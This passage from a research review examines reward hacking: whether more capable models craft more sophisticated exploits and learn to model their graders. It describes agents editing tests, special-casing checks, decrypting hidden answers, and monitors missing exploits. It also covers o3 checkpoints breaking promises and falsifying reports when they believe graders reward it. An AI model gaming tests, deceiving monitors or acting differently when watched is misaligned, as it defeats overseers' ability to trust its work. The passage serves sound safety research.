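Zhong and colleagues found that their agents exploited impossible tasks more often when the original versions were easier. This is compatible with Thaman's result, because Thaman made honest work harder without changing the exploits. In Zhong and colleagues' tasks, an honest solution was impossible at every level of difficulty, so a harder original task didn't make honesty less rewarding. It did make exploits harder, since an agent might have to understand several files before it could fool the tests.

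*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied the difficulty of the games and the difficulty of the exploit in separate experiments. Most models hacked more when the games became harder, for instance because players had fewer guesses in Wordle, and less when the hidden answer became harder to reach. Greater capability could therefore raise or lower the rate of hacking, because both honest work and the exploit are easier for a better model.

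### Closed loopholes

Evaluators have also made exploits harder, so models from different periods may have faced different defenses. Thaman tested four defenses: limiting which files agents could read, randomizing file names and intermediate values, checking each step, and moving the grader out of reach. Together they reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

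Agents that lose an exploit do not always switch to another one. Moving the grader out of reach was enough to reduce the exploit rate to 3.8%, and limiting file access reduced it to 4.1%. A single defense would hardly change the total if agents always switched. Most of these exploits evidently depended on an easy opportunity, and many agents went back to honest work or failed when it disappeared.

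The Qwen agents that tried to get around blocked GitHub commands were more persistent than the models Thaman tested. The Qwen agents were in training and could earn reward by finding another way around the block, while Thaman tested finished models for at most 15 minutes per task. Training may therefore make agents more persistent than we would expect from these short tests.

A defense can also change which model looks worse. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, because that model mostly exploited tasks by editing the tests. Models that wrote deceptive code could still do so. Hiding the tests completely brought successful exploits close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

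Thaman's 87.7% is an average over all models, so we can't tell from it alone whether the surviving exploits came mainly from stronger models, as the capability hypothesis predicts.

### Kinds of exploit

Exploit rates say nothing about how sophisticated the exploits were, so the methods need a separate comparison. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort successful exploits of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks into four types:

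- Editing the tests
- Changing what counts as equal
- Keeping a record of earlier calls
- Special-casing particular tests

For both GPT-5 and o3, every type of exploit made up more than 14% of the model's total. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of exploits by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder.

Editing a test takes one step and works on almost any test the agent can change. One of o3's exploits was much more intricate. A test required two database fields to be unequal, then compared their order, then required them to be equal. The model changed the order comparison to set a hidden marker, and changed the equality check to give a different answer once the marker was set. The exploit needed both changes and was tailored to that sequence of checks. It would still be obvious to someone reading the code.

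This is more sophisticated than editing a test, but capability doesn't explain which models did it. Opus 4.1 was a strong model that mostly edited tests, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet once counted calls to a function to return a different answer the second time. The type of exploit was more closely associated with a model's developer than with its capability.

The kind of exploit also depended on the task. When only one test was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased it. A model can pass a single wrong test by returning a stored answer for that input, but to pass contradictory tests it has to return a result that changes between checks or counts as equal to two different values. The models may therefore have used intricate exploits partly because simpler ones couldn't pass the tests, which is one way a better evaluator can lead to more sophisticated exploits.

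Some exploits were also hard for another model to recognize. Opus 4.1 once changed a database program to satisfy a wrong test and said the change was for compatibility with older software. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had deliberately invented it or had misunderstood the task. In general, monitors detected 86–89% of exploits on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks. Longer programs may hide even simple exploits, so whether an exploit escapes detection can depend as much on the size of the task as on the skill of the model.

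Thaman's results also show that the type of exploit differed between models. Those with the lowest nonzero rates, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, mainly found leaked answers, while o3 and R1-Zero mainly altered the evaluation and skipped required steps. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never loaded the trained model, so it submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. This exploit took some investigation and was tailored to that checker, but it was simple, and the grader caught it by recalculating the figures.

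### How far models go to find a hidden answer

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes closest to measuring sophistication directly. It varied the number of steps an exploit took while keeping the game the same. In its Wordle experiment, each of five models played 30 runs at each of six levels of concealment.

| Level | What the agent must do to reach the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Open a file whose location the prompt gives |
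| 1 | List the files in the home folder and pick the right one |
| 2 | Look one folder down |
| 3 | Look two folders down, with decoys at each level |
| 4 | Search a more crowded set of folders |
| 5 | Search the same crowded folders, find the key in a separate folder and decrypt the file |

Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked only at level 0. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also hacked at higher levels, though less often as the levels became harder. Gemini probably hacked at the top level, level 5, at least once. In one of its reasoning records, it planned to reuse an approach based on a decrypted file from the previous game, and the answer was encrypted only at level 5.

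This could support the capability hypothesis, because the three models that continued also had the highest win rates without hacking in the benchmark's wider set of games with hidden answers. Claude won 73%, Gemini 72% and GPT-5-Codex 65%, compared with 63% for Qwen and 57% for Kimi. But GPT-5-Codex was only slightly ahead of Qwen, and counting all types of game, Kimi won more often than GPT-5-Codex.

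The stopping points also don't show the limits of what the models can do. Going from level 0 to level 1 only takes a command to list files, which any of these agents can use. In the wider set of games, where the default was level 2, Qwen hacked in 12% of its runs with hidden answers and Kimi in 1.8%. Both models could find an answer one folder down, but in Wordle they apparently didn't look for one unless the prompt mentioned it.

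Inclination therefore matters as well as skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models that continued beyond level 0 in Wordle, but it hacked in only 1.8% of runs in the wider set of games, the same rate as Kimi. Yet it exploited planted programming bugs in 36% of runs. A model's willingness to use one kind of exploit is evidently a poor guide to its willingness to use another.

The levels also measure only one mark of sophistication, the number of dependent steps an exploit takes. Finding and decrypting a file takes more steps than opening one, but it doesn't require the agent to understand how its evaluator makes mistakes. The environment recorded every time an agent read the file, so no exploit could escape detection.

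### The comparison that is missing

None of the six benchmarks varies capability alone. They mostly compare finished products that also differ in their post-training. Some training runs do vary only model size, and the discussion of evaluator modeling covers them.

A better comparison would take one family of models in several sizes and give each size the same post-training, tools and effort setting. Every model would attempt the same tasks, then a second set chosen for each model so that it could honestly solve half of them. The first set would show what happens when a better model replaces a weaker one in the same job. The second would remove the advantage stronger models get from finding the work easier.

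The researchers would then block the simple exploits and vary the number of steps in those that remained, as in the Wordle experiment. They would test each number of steps with and without a hint that an exploit exists. Runs with the hint would measure a model's ability to exploit the grader, while runs without it would also measure whether the model looks for an exploit unprompted.

If larger models reached higher levels of sophistication only when given a hint, greater capability would be making more sophisticated exploits possible without changing what models do by default, which would favor the simplicity hypothesis. If larger models also reached higher levels without a hint, that would support the capability hypothesis much more strongly than exploit rates do.

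Such a test would need far more than 30 runs per level. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between exploit rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 runs for each model at each level. With four model sizes, six levels, and runs with and without a hint, the total is about 9,600 runs. Thaman puts the cost of complex tasks on leading models at $5 to $50 per run. At those prices, the full test could cost between $48,000 and $480,000, although short games with small models should be much cheaper.

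## Whether policies learn to model their evaluator

A benchmark can record that a model used an exploit without showing whether the model predicted that its grader would accept it. Whether models make this prediction may matter more to how exploits develop than the exploit rate does. Although reward training uses only scores, it can produce a policy that predicts its evaluator's verdicts. If these predictions help the policy score well, training will reinforce the habit of making them, just as it reinforces careful arithmetic in a policy that solves mathematics problems.

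A policy that predicts its evaluator well can search for exploits deliberately instead of finding them by chance. The simplicity hypothesis allows for policies that learn to predict their evaluator, as long as their exploits don't depend on that ability. Evidence against the hypothesis therefore has to show both that the ability grows and that exploits depend on it.

### Exploiting only what goes unnoticed

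A small calculation shows why training would favor the selective exploits that Ngo and colleagues predict, which a policy uses only where it expects to escape notice. Suppose an exploit gains 1 if it goes unnoticed and loses 1 if a reviewer catches it, and reviewers catch 60% of exploits. A policy that exploits every opportunity averages −0.2 per opportunity, so training discourages it. Now suppose a policy predicts with accuracy a whether reviewers would catch it, and exploits only when it expects to get away with it. Its average is

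0.4a − 0.6(1 − a) = a − 0.6

A policy that predicts with 90% accuracy gains 0.3 per opportunity, so training encourages it to be selective. Below 60% accuracy, the policy loses on average, so the same reviewers can train it to be honest.

Ngo and colleagues' examples require very different amounts of understanding. A policy needs little to match its answers to the supervisor's stated views. It would need far more to work out which lies could be exposed by current tools for inspecting a model's internals, and tell only lies that those tools would miss. Models have some of the necessary knowledge. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. But answering such questions doesn't show that a model would use those facts unprompted to choose an action.

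A policy's behavior can depend on whether it is being evaluated even if the policy knows nothing about its evaluator. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that mutate and compete. The organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behavior while researchers were evaluating them and resume it afterwards. They had no concept of a researcher, so selection must have tied the behavior to some feature of the test conditions. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) reports that reinforcement learning could widen the gap between language models' monitored and unmonitored behavior even when training did not reward that gap. This mostly did not happen in a control model without the traits the researchers had implanted. Researchers therefore need more evidence than a change in behavior under observation to show that a policy models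 its evaluator.

### Three abilities and when they appear

Beigi and colleagues looked for evaluator modeling as it developed. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 competitive programming problems. The model saw only the problem statements. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set, and a complete set supplied the gold reward.

The proxy's test system had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything, end the test process early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. An answer counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the complete tests.

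At regular checkpoints, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether it could pass despite being wrong. The model got no test results. Two other language models scored the replies, and their scores matched human judgments in 92% of the cases that people checked. The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before it writes a reply.

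| Development | Training step, from replies | Training step, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicts acceptance | 47 | 43 |
| Reasons about exploits | 103 | 96 |
| Exploits at least 25% of the time | 164 (from submitted programs) | Not applicable |

The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the proxy's tests rose to 86%. The exploit rate eventually approached 65%.

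The replies also helped to predict exploitation before it became common, providing information that the current exploit rate did not. Beigi and colleagues calculated an evaluator-modeling score, the share of known exploits for which the model clearly showed all three abilities. Checkpoints with a high score but an exploit rate below 5% had an average exploit rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that had a low score but were already exploiting 15–30% of the time.

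The model may have started using exploits before it worked them out. At step 40 in the sorting example from the beginning of this reference, it submitted the object that equals anything and treated the answer as legitimate. This was about 60 steps before its reasoning about exploits passed the threshold. In its reasoning at step 40, the model described 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions and acknowledged only 11% as wrong. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and acknowledged 74% as wrong.

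Plausibly, blind selection found a loophole, repeated rewards taught the model what the tests accept, and the exploit spread faster once the model could recognize why it worked. If so, the model's understanding helped spread the exploit more than it helped discover it.

The questions also helped the model considerably, because they raised the possibility that the evaluator was limited, included a finished solution, and asked how that solution might pass. Recognizing an exploit under these conditions is much easier than inventing one. Nearly a third of the exploit reasoning in the model's answers was missing from what it wrote while solving problems. The model may have used that reasoning without writing it down, or the questions may have prompted it.

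Beigi and colleagues tested whether exploits depend on these abilities by removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations while it worked. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Accuracy on programming problems with no evaluator to exploit fell only from 61% to 59%.

This is the study's best evidence that evaluator modeling contributes to exploitation, but the intervention was imprecise. It also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the proxy's tests and increased ordinary failures. If the exploit rate was near its final level of 65% beforehand, a drop of 26 points would have left more than half of the exploits in place. Some of those may have been habits that the policy could now carry out without making a prediction.

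### Models of different sizes

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models, using the same tests, reward definition and training budget. These are their final results, including base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Evaluator-modeling score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
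| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | Above 0.48 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, base | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The first three rows are the main size comparison. Both measures rose with model size, with the largest jump between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This comparison tests the hypotheses more directly than the benchmarks of finished products do, because the models received the same kind of reward training against the same evaluator.

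The increase from 7 to 14 billion parameters is weaker evidence for an effect of size than it looks, because Beigi and colleagues' score of 0.62 is for the 7-billion-parameter base model, while their main 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned. The larger model scored only 0.04 higher than the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. They also list a 32-billion-parameter model among those they trained, but their discussion of size gives no result for it. That result would have helped show whether evaluator modeling keeps growing or levels off.

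The smallest model may have scored low for several reasons. It may have been unable to represent the evaluator's errors, or it may have sampled too few successful exploits during training to learn from them. It may also have been too weak at programming to judge the solutions it was shown, since the score requires the model to judge both whether a solution is correct and whether the evaluator would accept it. A longer run, or one that began with examples of successful exploits, could help distinguish these explanations.

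The results for Llama 3 show that greater ability does not always lead to more exploitation. The instruction-tuned version had the highest score in the table, above that of a Qwen model with nearly twice as many parameters, but it exploited the tests less often than the other instruction-tuned models. Size is evidently not the only factor in either measure. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed the behavior while leaving the ability intact.

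None of these figures measures inventiveness. The researchers knew all three loopholes in advance, and each takes only a step or two to exploit. The rise in the exploit rate from 8% to 65% shows only that larger models found and used the loopholes more often. The largest model with a reported result is also far smaller than the most capable models of 2026, so the apparent threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is weak evidence of how frontier models behave.

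### When the evaluator changes

A policy that had memorized one trick should stop earning reward when developers block that trick. Beigi and colleagues tested this by copying the 14-billion-parameter model at about step 180, when its exploit rate was 40%, and continuing to train the copies with different rewards. The copies received no notice of the change.

Three copies of the model each had two of the loopholes closed and the third left open. Sixty steps later, each copy used the open loophole in 49–61% of its answers, and that loophole accounted for 85–91% of its exploits. The model's ability to explain the open loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that loophole did.

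Beigi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model redirects its evaluator modeling toward whatever still earns reward. The order of events supports this interpretation, but training could produce much of the same result even if the model had no understanding of the tests. If the original model was already using all three exploits some of the time, closing two would leave only one for training to reinforce, and the model would shift to it.

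In another copy, they closed all three loopholes, and the model's evaluator-modeling score stayed at about 0.73. This condition could have shown whether the model would invent a fourth exploit, but the published results cover how well it recognizes the known ones.

The gold reward gave a similar result. When a copy trained on the complete tests, its exploit rate dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while its score again stayed near 0.73. Correct rewards suppressed the exploits without removing the ability, which makes sense because an accurate reward doesn't penalize a policy for knowing what a weak test would miss. That knowledge may even help it write better code.

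After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues restored the faulty tests. The exploit rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it took 164 steps to reach that level in the original run. They connect this rapid return to the persistent score. However, the copy was still exploiting the tests in 3% of its answers when the faulty tests returned. At that rate, about 39% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one exploit, so ordinary selection would have had many exploits to reinforce from the start. The rebound shows that suppressed behavior can return quickly, but it isn't strong evidence that evaluator modeling caused the rebound.

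By contrast, 70 steps of training on random rewards lowered the evaluator-modeling score from 0.74 toward its original level of about 0.15, so the ability isn't permanent. It seems to last as long as the reward is consistent enough to be worth predicting, even if the reward is correct. However, random rewards may also have damaged the model's general ability to answer the questions.

### What a model believes its grader wants

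In these experiments, the policy still has to learn about each new evaluator from rewards. A more demanding test would change only what the policy believes about its evaluator and check whether its behavior changes accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training.

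*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. In the paper's example, a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped exploits the grader from habit, without considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model might behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

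Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. One copy of a checkpoint learned that OpenAI's code grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The styles had no effect on correctness. One choice, for example, was between single and double quotation marks. The measure was

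rate(grader prefers f, user prefers the alternative) − rate(grader prefers the alternative, user prefers f)

where each rate is how often the model used style f. A positive difference means that the grader's preference had more influence than the user's.

The model must also learn that users have the opposite preference. If it learned only that graders like single quotes, it might start using them because it assumed users liked them too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In one trial that did state them, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, so its action alone would have made it appear to care more about users.

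Across 14 programming evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional European law. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between the other parties, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The grader's influence clearly increased on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

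Højmark and colleagues then tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
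|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as they usually did in its training. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap.

This comes close to the test that would have shown whether the robot claw's policy modeled its evaluator, which was to change the camera angle and see if the policy adjusted without further training. The o3 checkpoints changed their behavior to suit a new description of the grader, although nobody had rewarded the new behavior. But the adjustment was easy, because the documents described what the grader would reward, and the model only had to change its punctuation or break a single promise. It didn't have to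 discover an error in its evaluator.

Training on simple exploits can also make a model more sensitive to its grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained versions of two open models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that the grader's average advantage in one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one crude exploit seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something more general, which it could apply to an unrelated preference.

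The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend. They can't separate the effects of greater capability and more reinforcement learning, because both increased during the run. But all four checkpoints came from the same model, so differences in size or developer can't explain the change.

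### Can we trust what models write about graders?

Much of the other evidence comes from models' written reasoning. In a March 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI examined the same o3 run and found that the model increasingly reasoned about scoring and oversight that its task hadn't mentioned. In alignment evaluations, for example, the share of samples where it explicitly said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not trained on tasks of that kind.

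The simplest objection is that these remarks are imitation. Models have read a great deal about tests, graders and cheating, and reward training can spread a manner of speaking for no good reason, as the goblin habit showed. Longer reasoning would also give a model more chances to mention a grader, but OpenAI found that reasoning about graders increased even where the total length of reasoning stayed about the same. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and its reasoning about evaluation increased over training. It did not increase when the instructions said that a low score would block deployment. A verbal habit should have depended less on the incentive.

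Models might also choose an action first and then find a justification. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes models going to great lengths to interpret a bad action as what their developers really wanted. The post acknowledges a related problem, that a model's reasoning didn't directly reveal why it took a misaligned action.

The absence of such remarks is also hard to interpret. On the task with the regulatory reports, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

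Changing a model's beliefs avoids most of these problems, because the experiment measures what the model does. A justification written after the fact can't explain why two copies with opposite beliefs acted so differently. Simple imitation can't explain it either, because the documents described what graders reward but never showed a model responding to them.

Studies of models' internal representations provide similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had been using the representation to earn reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that penalizing changes in how a model processes the prompt,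 but not changes in its answers, kept exploit rates below 3% on tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Learned exploits may therefore depend on changes in how a policy interprets the task, though not necessarily on a model of the evaluator.

An objection that is harder to answer is that training fits behavior to graders without models doing much predicting. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A model that pursued approval flexibly would drop a behavior once it learned that the behavior no longer pleased anyone. But when users tell Claude Opus that they dislike being oversold on its results, it readily agrees and then keeps doing it, which looks much more like a habit left over from training than flexible pursuit of approval.

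In the comments on the post, a researcher who worked on the o3 studies cited the belief experiments as evidence of flexible pursuit. nostalgebraist replied that they already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The remaining disagreement is about how much ordinary behavior this adaptation explains. One commenter doubted that reflexes and flexible pursuit are sharply distinct, because more varied training could make the reflexes respond to more features of the situation.

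This distinction matters for the two hypotheses because reflexes formed by blind selection will mostly be simple, whereas flexible prediction would let a policy design an exploit for an evaluator it had never encountered. The belief experiments show some flexibility in a model trained extensively with reinforcement learning, but only in single-step choices.

The o3 run also shows that evaluator modeling can increase without a matching increase in exploits. OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments while reasoning about graders increased. Knowing what a grader will check also helps a policy that does its tasks honestly, so even an evaluator that is hard to exploit may train this ability. A policy could then have the ability long before it encounters an evaluator weak enough to exploit.

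No experiment has yet connected better evaluator modeling to more elaborate exploits. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to look for this connection. They could teach models of several sizes that a grader never checks some part of a long task, without describing how to exploit this, and then count the dependent steps in the exploits the models produce. A control group would learn that the grader checks everything. If larger models built longer exploits only when they were taught about the unchecked part, their exploits would depend on evaluator modeling in the way the capability hypothesis predicts. If every model just left the unchecked part undone, evaluator modeling would have led only to a simple exploit.
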